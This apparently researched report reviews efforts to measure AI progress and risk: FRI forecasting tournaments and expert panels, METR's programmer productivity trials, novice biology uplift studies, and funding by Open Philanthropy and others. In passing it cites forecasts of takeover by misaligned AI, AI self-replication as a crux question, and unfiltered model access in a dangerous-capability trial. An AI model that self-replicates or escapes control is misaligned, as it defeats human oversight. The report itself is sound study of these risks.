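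Different views about when powerful AI would arrive could have explained some of the gap. FRI tested this in a survey after the tournament by asking people to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, down from nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

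It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. In both groups, those who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of risk. That might favour the superforecasters, but Hadshar points out that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' views. The superforecasters were better only at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

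The experts were not a random sample of their field either. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out, at 51% compared with 19%. Other skilled forecasters have also given much higher figures. Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. Its question was worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

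When probabilities are low, the format of the question can greatly affect people's estimates. In a related survey of the public, FRI got estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when it asked for percentages. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but FRI had not tested this.

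Even if everyone could wait until 2100, scoring would do little to show which of these low forecasts was more accurate. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 3%. By the formula above, a superforecaster who says 0.38% should expect a Brier score only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or 0.0007, worse than someone who says exactly 3%. Luck on a single ordinary question could easily change their scores by more than that.

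### Agreement on the near future

The tournament's participants disagreed far less about the next few years. FRI found surprisingly high agreement between the people most and least worried about AI on 45 short-term indicators, including the MATH and MMLU scores that Open Philanthropy later cited in its benchmark call. However, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that AI experts generally expected AI to reach certain milestones somewhat sooner than the other participants did.

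By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
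|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This result is embarrassing for the superforecasters and poor for the experts. If the Olympiad question is treated as yes-or-no, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% earns a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% earns 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

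However, the experts did no better than the superforecasters across the full set of 38 questions. One reason may be that experts tended to expect more change of every kind. That helped them on AI but hurt them on green technology, where progress was slow. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

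FRI had hoped to use people's short-term accuracy to judge whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. So far it can't, because the correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

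Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even that did not clearly beat extending the trend. These results are a good argument for paying people to collect long runs of data on AI, such as METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete.

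Taking a median helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If one person gives an event a 40% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.185. The median of the two forecasts, 65%, scores 0.1225. But a median helps little when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, as they did about AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

The format may be one reason so few people changed their minds. Participants complained about large teams of mostly anonymous users, hasty notes and long waits for replies. One wished for calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions.

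FRI tried something closer to this in April and May 2023, with money from Open Philanthropy. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Open Philanthropy's staff and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts, so the funder helped choose one side of the debate. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

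Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but neither changed its estimates much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

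FRI also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. It wanted them to resolve by 2030, so that the two sides would not have to wait until 2100 to learn something. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could replicate itself, a question Open Philanthropy later cited in its benchmark call. FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

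This is low because the sceptics gave a positive finding only a 1% chance. Such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%, so on average they expected it to add less than 0.01 percentage points. Even after a positive finding, they would still be far below the worried group. Most of the expected movement was in the worried group, who would become somewhat less worried if the finding never came.

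The most awkward result for the impacts call was that neither AI's near-term economic effects nor progress in many of its capabilities was a strong crux. Measuring these may be useful for other reasons, such as planning for unemployment, but on this evidence it won't do much to settle the argument about extinction. The study had only 22 participants and a limited set of questions, and FRI thinks better benchmarks could still produce better cruxes.

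The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics' median probability that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. They differed most on timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been bad for less intelligent ones.

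Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the deadlock in the original tournament. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since someone could reasonably believe that AI will be harmless until it is very powerful and then extremely dangerous.

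### The standing panel

Forecasts from a single tournament soon go out of date. The participants in 2022 made their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT appeared, and many of them would presumably give different answers now. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the FRI research director says his preferred model is the way economists track inflation. Since the 1960s, a regular survey in the United States has asked professional forecasters what they expect inflation, growth and unemployment to be. Officials can see how expectations change and check old forecasts against what happened.

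FRI's version for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly collects forecasts from experts. In September 2025 FRI still described it as forthcoming. When Open Philanthropy closed the impacts call, it mentioned a panel on the same subject. It did not name the grantee, but the panel was probably LEAP.

Who is on the panel matters as much as asking them repeatedly. FRI wants forecasts from the kinds of experts governments consult, most of whom would never join a forecasting website, and it compares their forecasts with those of generalists who have good track records. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, has been surprised by how few experts in the AI industry, AI policy and other fields expect AI to transform the world in the way the heads of AI companies predict. He wants to recruit more people who do expect it, so that the two groups can compete on the same questions.

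The early signs resemble the results of the 2022 tournament. Rosenberg wrote in 2026 that most forecasters were substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities, with exceptions such as the results of uplift studies. He found the evidence on adoption, social effects and risk less clear. He was underwhelmed by how typical experts and superforecasters had done on benchmark questions, and he thought identifying individuals whom people should trust would be far more useful. FRI plans to use LEAP to identify "Top AI forecasters".

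That will take time, because a large panel will always include some members who were just lucky. If 300 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three of them would get at least nine right. FRI would need to choose its top forecasters on one set of questions and then check that they stay ahead on another, as Tetlock's superforecasters did in the 2010s. It also needs skill at predicting benchmark scores to carry over to predicting unemployment or disaster, and the 2022 tournament gives no reason to assume that it will.

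### Machines as forecasters

Open Philanthropy's $100,000 grant to FRI under the benchmark call was for a benchmark of how well LLMs make forecasts. Good Ventures does not name the benchmark in its record of the grant, but the description fits ForecastBench, which FRI uses to compare AI forecasts with those of people.

Unlike most other benchmark tasks, forecasting can use questions about events that have not yet happened, so a model can't have memorised the answers and testers never run out of questions. But testers have to wait for the outcomes.

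Suppose a superforecaster and a model both answer three questions. The first event happens and the other two do not.

| Question | Outcome | Superforecaster | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut interest rates next month? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Will the prime minister resign this year? | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will parliament pass the housing bill by July? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
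| Average | | | 0.0275 | | 0.087 |

The superforecaster wins, but about two-thirds of the difference comes from the housing bill. If parliament had passed it, the superforecaster would have scored 0.64 on that question and the model 0.36, and the model would have won overall. A fair comparison therefore needs many questions. Both sides also have to answer the same ones, because anyone can get a low score on questions with obvious answers.

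When Coefficient Giving opened a call for projects on AI and forecasting in late 2025, it wrote that AI forecasters were close to matching the pooled forecasts of ordinary people, and that it expected AI to equal or beat the best superforecasters soon. Rosenberg later said that ForecastBench's results suggested AI would catch up with top human forecasters in roughly a year if the trend continued. This estimate is only an extrapolation, though simple extrapolations did better than most people in the 2022 tournament.

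Rosenberg thinks that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. A civil servant could then ask the exact question she cares about and give the model confidential documents to read. Researchers looking for cruxes could ask for thousands of conditional forecasts, which people find tedious to produce. The forecasts used in the debate about AI risk would be the hardest to trust, because nobody has shown that skill at predicting next month's interest rates, whether in a model or a superforecaster, extends to unprecedented events decades away.

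### What the forecasts cost

FRI has received much more than any of the benchmark developers. Its two largest grants, plus $100,000 for the forecasting benchmark and $60,000 for analysing historical forecasts, total $16.5 million, about 30 times what Carnegie Mellon received for the project behind TheAgentCompany. Good Ventures lists these larger grants for forecasting from 2021 to early 2025.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
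|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | $10,080,000 | February 2025 | General support |
| ARLIS | $7,993,780 | September 2021 | Forecasting platforms |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $6,305,675 | December 2022 | Science of forecasting |
| Metaculus | $2,750,000 | April 2024 | Platform development |
| Sage | $550,000 | May 2024 | Software tools for forecasting |
| University of Pennsylvania | $275,000 | October 2021 | Planning a forecasting tournament |

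Metaculus runs a website where anyone can make forecasts and see how accurate they were. Not all of this money was for AI, because the platforms host questions on many subjects. Rosenberg says that most of FRI's own funding has gone to work on AI or on automating forecasts.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving announced on 25 February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Less than three weeks earlier, it had closed its call on AI and forecasting, for which it had planned to give $8–10 million. It told applicants that it would now fund fewer projects than it had announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it will continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for AI. It gave no reason for the closure in either notice.

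In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Marcus Abramovitch argued that the movement should stop funding forecasting. He had more to gain from praising forecasting than from attacking it, since he was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction website Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on another, Polymarket. He estimated that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without showing that it had led to better decisions, while donors to other causes could point to hens out of cages or children who had not died of malaria. He thought forecasting had survived because it was fun, had become part of the movement's culture and made people feel productive. If forecasts were valuable, he argued, donors would be spending most of their money on answers to important questions, but much of it had gone to platforms and tools.

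Rosenberg replied that FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models become more capable, and had advised senior American national security officials. He said ForecastBench had also interested people in national security, but that he could not share the details of most of this work. He added that FRI's research had appeared in the International AI Safety Report and other publications that policymakers read. He thought it fairer to compare FRI with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose influence is also diffuse, than with charities that hand out mosquito nets.

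His best example is the benchmark call. He said the 2022 tournament had partly inspired it by showing that most existing benchmarks would soon be saturated and that progress on them would not settle the dispute about risk. Outsiders can check this, because Open Philanthropy used the tournament's results to make the same points when it explained the call. Forecasting research therefore helped to direct $25 million, more than FRI has received from Open Philanthropy in the grants on record.

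But this success is narrow. The organisation that changed its plans was FRI's own funder, which already believed in forecasting and used it to judge its grants. The value of the influence also depends on the quality of the benchmarks, which have not resolved the disagreement between the two camps. Abramovitch's challenge was to show a better decision about something people care about in itself, and a call for proposals is still several steps away from that.

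The confidential examples could be much stronger or much weaker. Rosenberg said FRI mainly shares such details with its funders and lets them judge the value. Coefficient Giving may therefore have seen more than anyone else outside FRI. It closed the fund but kept the option of making the grants it considers most important. This suggests it found some of the work worthwhile and was less convinced by the rest, though it may also have had other reasons, such as staffing.

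One commenter raised the possibility that FRI had influenced AI companies for the worse. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction very low, so a company that relied on them might take fewer precautions. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts have largely agreed so far. Their agreement is reassuring only if they are right, and he acknowledges that both groups have tended to underestimate AI's capabilities.

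Abramovitch is more persuasive about platforms than about expert panels. Prediction markets now attract billions of dollars from private investors, so philanthropists have little reason to subsidise another website. But nobody would make money from asking economists every few months how AI will affect employment, even though governments may spend huge sums based on the answer. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, another charity funder, defended forecasting for a different reason, arguing that writing precise questions and bringing disagreements into the open can improve an institution's judgement whatever the final forecast is, even though hardly any institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%.

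Moving the grants into the AI fund should make the choice clearer, because forecasting projects must now compete with technical safety research and other work on AI. The move may not save much money, since Abramovitch himself expects Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027. The funder could also supply some of the evidence he asked for without revealing confidential information. Its staff already predict the outcomes of their grants, so it could publish how accurate those predictions were and name a few grants it made or turned down because of a forecast.

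## Experiments with people: productivity and biology studies

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In 2025 two research teams asked experts how much AI would help people with real work, and both times the experts expected more help than people got.

### From a model's score to a person's result

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions on a benchmark about repairing boilers. A householder with a broken boiler has to ask the right question, get a correct answer and then do the repair, and the benchmark measures only the second step. If she asks the right question 60% of the time and follows a correct answer properly half the time, she succeeds in 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 27%, of cases. A better model that correctly answers 99% of the questions raises this only to about 30%. If she would have succeeded 25% of the time with a repair video instead, the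 first model adds only 2 percentage points.

Researchers would ideally compare the same person's result on a task with AI and without it, but a person's first attempt affects their second. A randomised trial instead assigns people at random to work with or without AI, so that the two groups are similar on average. If the groups are small, one can still end up with more of the able people by chance.

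Open Philanthropy listed such trials first among the project ideas in its 2023 call on real-world impacts. One of its two examples was *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), a study from the code-hosting company GitHub. Programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub's AI assistant took about one hour, compared with two for those without it. In the other example, consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than those without it, but did some tasks worse.

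### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

METR studied work closer to ordinary programming in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers thought the web server task was unlike most programming and probably similar to code the model had trained on. They recruited 16 experienced programmers through their professional networks and by contacting active contributors to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code.

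Each programmer listed real bugs and improvements to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The team then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the programmer could use AI. If so, the programmer could use any AI tool or none. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The team randomly assigned tasks rather than people, so the same 16 programmers worked both with and without AI. This helps a small trial a great deal. If the team had split the programmers into two groups of eight, one unusually fast programmer could have changed the result. The team also fixed the list of tasks before randomly assigning them, because AI can lead programmers to write more code, or to split their work into more pieces, without getting more done.

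Becker and colleagues measured the change in working time as:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

They found that *S* was +19%, so tasks took longer with AI. The table applies the forecasts and the result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
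| Programmers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The raw averages differed even more, by 34%. The tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts, so the team adjusted for this.

Screen recordings show that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

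### Objections to the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code extremely well, and their projects were large and complicated. The AI was also unreliable and lacked background knowledge that regular contributors had. These conditions are far from universal, and the same tools might save a lot of time for someone starting a small program from scratch.

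Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and the team saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of practice. It is harder to rule out that programmers who rely heavily on AI declined to take part. Participants also reported their own working times and knew which tasks allowed AI, although the recordings gave the team a partial check.

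With so few people, the estimate is imprecise: the confidence interval runs from 2% slower to 39% slower, so the true effect could be close to zero. METR (2025) was therefore much more confident that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" than that AI slows programmers down. That seems right, because the programmers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would be a large overestimate even if the true effect were zero.

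Open Philanthropy does not appear to have paid for this trial. Becker and colleagues name no funder, and METR lists the trial among the work its independent donors made possible. Ajeya Cotra appears in the acknowledgements only as a reviewer.

### The follow-up that programmers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. METR now paid participants $50 an hour. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It estimated a 4% cut for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

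METR considers these figures very weak evidence about how much AI now helps, because programmers had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid being assigned to do them without AI, and one said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

This can bias the result badly. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three. AI would cut her total time by 21.5%. If she submits only the seven, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 5%.

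Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. People using agents often worked on something else while the agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This conclusion is plausible but relies partly on programmers' expectations, which the first trial showed to be unreliable. Programmers may hold back the tasks they expect AI to help with most, but they may be wrong about which tasks those are. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 20% after an attempt to adjust for the missing tasks and people, but its author deliberately chose values on the high side.

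METR has no easy way to fix this. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive experiments. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop participants from withholding any but make the work more artificial, as in GitHub's trial. Or it could bar some programmers from using AI at all, but then even more of the keenest AI users would decline to take part, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

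### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology trials matter for safety as well as productivity, since a model that helps untrained people do advanced laboratory work might help a few of them build a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give novices such laboratory help. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or had been short.

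The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three of these formed the core sequence, which stood in for producing a virus but used low-risk materials. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Assigning people makes more sense here than assigning tasks, because people who learned something from a model would still know it when working without one. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

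The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Before the study, Hong and colleagues calculated how many participants they needed by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a separate survey, experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people.

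| People finishing the core sequence | Internet only (76 people) | AI and internet (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 14 | 31 |
| Experts' and superforecasters' forecast | 9 | 21 |
| Result | 5 | 4 |

6.6% of the internet group finished, compared with 5.2% of the AI group. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical.

Novices with AI were clearly much less successful than anyone had expected, but how AI affected their chances is much less clear. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, this range corresponds to between one and 13 of the 77 people with AI finishing. The range still includes the planning assumption that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.1.

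### How many people such a trial needs

The trial lost most of its statistical power because the tasks were so hard. If *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 8.57 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

This sample size gives a trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard Hong and colleagues used for their plan. The required sample size grows quickly as the gap between the two rates shrinks.

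| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | about 75 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2.0 | about 350 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% | 1.4 | about 1,800 |
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | about 100 |

Hong and colleagues had enough people to detect the effect in the top row, but their success rate was similar to those in the middle two rows. They calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would detect it only 36% of the time.

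The bottom row suggests using easier tasks, but success at an easier task is weaker evidence that someone could do the dangerous one. Partial credit also helps, as it does on benchmarks where every model scores near zero. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group reached the step. These 21 results are not independent, because the people who got past one step were the ones who attempted the next.

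Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under their model, there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. The estimate is for a single task, and the team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it only suggests modest help, which another trial should check.

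The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without it. This difference was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but leaving out the others can undo the balance that random assignment creates. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

### Why good scores did not help more

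Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, including two parts of LAB-Bench. Experts write many benchmark questions in technical language, but novices may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. On one core task, the models often gave incorrect information. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but did not ask for the right ones more often.

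People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that part of the difficulty was physical skill, which is easier to learn by watching someone. Many participants also made little use of what the models could do, including the 40% of the AI group who never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used AI more heavily did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

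Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. METR's programmers believed throughout their study that AI was helping them. Perhaps failure is easier to see in laboratory work, where the cells die, than in programming, where the programmer eventually gets the program working.

The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The trial did not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls for regular repeats in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and suggests testing people with more skill, such as PhD students.

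Open Philanthropy did not fund this trial. Hong and colleagues credit their funding to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body set up by AI companies), Sentinel Bio (a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics) and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The only visible link to Open Philanthropy is Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors. He had been on its staff, and it thanked him as a colleague in its 2025 call for better evaluations.

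The industry money creates a conflict of interest, because AI companies benefit if a trial finds that their models don't help novices. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The forum said in *Latest from the FMF*, which appears to announce the same trial, that a review by independent experts would determine whether and when the results came out. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its main measure before the work began and its analysis plan before learning who was in which group. These precautions make it hard to bias the result, though they would not have stopped the board from withholding it.

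### Other studies of people using AI in biology

A study published the same month had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Some novices had AI and others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on some of the tasks. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

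The two studies are compatible because novices can improve a great deal on a computer-based task by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they still have to do the physical work. Together, the studies suggest that by early 2026 models had made expert knowledge much easier to get, but there was still little evidence that they gave novices an expert's practical skills.

Most of the researchers in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues worked at Scale AI, a data company, or SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Open Philanthropy has funded SecureBio, but there is no record that it paid for this study.

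Open Philanthropy's example of a laboratory study was Lab-MM, which its 2025 call described in one line as a measure of how well models help novices with laboratory research. Lab-MM's results don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't use them to check the findings of Hong and colleagues. Its funder doesn't seem to be public either.

AI companies also run studies of this kind on their own models. Anthropic found that biologists with PhDs wrote better plans for a dangerous project with Claude Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, although reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable. This study is more recent and its participants were more skilled, but Anthropic sells the model, and the study tested only written plans.

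### What a trial costs

Neither METR nor Active Site gives the full cost of its trial, but participants' pay can be estimated from their hours. METR's 16 programmers worked for about 490 hours, or about $74,000 at $150 an hour. The biology participants attended for about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, not including the cost of the laboratory, materials and staff.

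A benchmark can cost more to build than a trial costs to run. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.7 million for the Center for Open Science's research benchmark. It gave FutureHouse $2.9 million for its biology benchmarks, more than Open Philanthropy spent on its entire call for proposals on AI's impacts. But once a benchmark exists, testing another model is cheap. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $4 per task on TheAgentCompany, or about $700 for all 175 office tasks. Repeating a trial for a new generation of models means recruiting and paying people again.

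Trials can also go out of date before their results are published. Hong and colleagues published theirs almost six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR was faster, publishing its first trial within about a month of finishing it. Benchmarks are not always quicker to produce than trials. The Center for Open Science published its first benchmark more than a year after receiving its grant.

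### Why the funder bought so few

Open Philanthropy spent far less on the impacts call than on benchmarks, and part of that money went to forecasting. It does not say how many people proposed trials, so a lack of good applications may explain some of the difference. It also has a separate biosecurity programme, so the $2 million may not be all it spent on studies of people.

Cost is probably part of the explanation. A trial to find out whether one generation of models doubles a novice's chances would take more than 100,000 hours of participants' time if it had 350 people in each group and ran as long as Active Site's. At $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $2 million, the entire budget of the impacts call.

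The funder's view of the risks probably mattered more. The funder was most worried about agents that act with little human help, and a trial of people using a chatbot provides little evidence about those. In its 2025 call, it again asked for agent benchmarks and mentioned trials with novices only briefly, as a subject for planning and policy work.

This reasoning works for an agent that breaks into computers on its own. It is less convincing for biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work. Even the US government testers who used LAB-Bench thought they would learn more from experiments with people in laboratories. Open Philanthropy had paid for the benchmark, but others paid for the largest public experiment of this kind.

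In March 2025, Open Philanthropy funded a small study of how well a group of experts working together did on SecureBio's virology test. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a grant of $37,000. The study gave a stronger human score to compare with AI models' scores, but it did not test whether AI helped anyone.

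## METR: the best-known evaluator, and why it took other money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which ran the trial with experienced programmers, is the best-known organisation that tests AI agents. Open Philanthropy used METR's work as a model for its 2023 call for benchmark proposals, but there doesn't seem to be a public record of a grant to METR, then or since.

### From the Alignment Research Center to METR

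Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It was then a team called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's non-profit. ARC mainly researched how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, while Barnes's team tested what agents could do on their own. ARC announced in September 2023 that the team would leave, and on 4 December the team became a separate non-profit called METR, according to METR's *Updates*. Open Philanthropy had opened its two calls less than a month earlier.

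Open Philanthropy supported ARC before the split. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists a $265,000 grant from March 2022 and a $1,250,000 grant from that November. The larger grant was to last two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*. Both grants were for general support, so ARC could spend the money on testing, other research or rent. Neither grant description mentions testing. Some of the money probably helped Barnes's team, but it is impossible to say how much.

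### The conflict of interest

When Ajeya Cotra surveyed researchers about her plans in September 2023, her husband, Christiano, was still ARC's executive director, so ARC Evals could not apply.

This excluded the team whose work was closest to what Cotra wanted. In her email to the people she surveyed, she described the measurements she hoped to fund as similar to ARC Evals' recent work. In the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy cited the team's task set as an example of an eligible project, and it expected most tasks in METR's standard format to qualify. The UK's AI Safety Institute was already using that format.

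Open Philanthropy also saw room for improvement in ARC Evals' grading, which had marked each attempt as complete, partially complete or incomplete, although an agent might take hundreds of actions on a difficult task. The funder suggested that experts could rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came to completing the task, or count how often a person had to step in and help.

Barnes and Christiano both commented on a draft of the call, so they still had influence over it despite the exclusion. METR could gain from the call without receiving a grant, because METR's format would become more useful and better known if applicants adopted it. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage in the call. It also requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends and former employers whose interests might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year.

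The marriage explains why the team could not apply in 2023, but it explains less about the years since. METR soon separated from ARC, Christiano left, and Open Philanthropy could have asked someone other than Cotra to assess a grant. It is unclear whether METR ever asked for a grant.

### Where METR's money comes from

METR received its first large institutional funding from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists brought together by the conference organisation TED. In October 2024, METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* that the group had raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, more than 11 times what Open Philanthropy had given ARC. The Audacious Project's funders include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, who mostly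 support other causes.

METR names many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and employees of the trading firm Jane Street. It also thanks Longview Philanthropy, the German charity adviser Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

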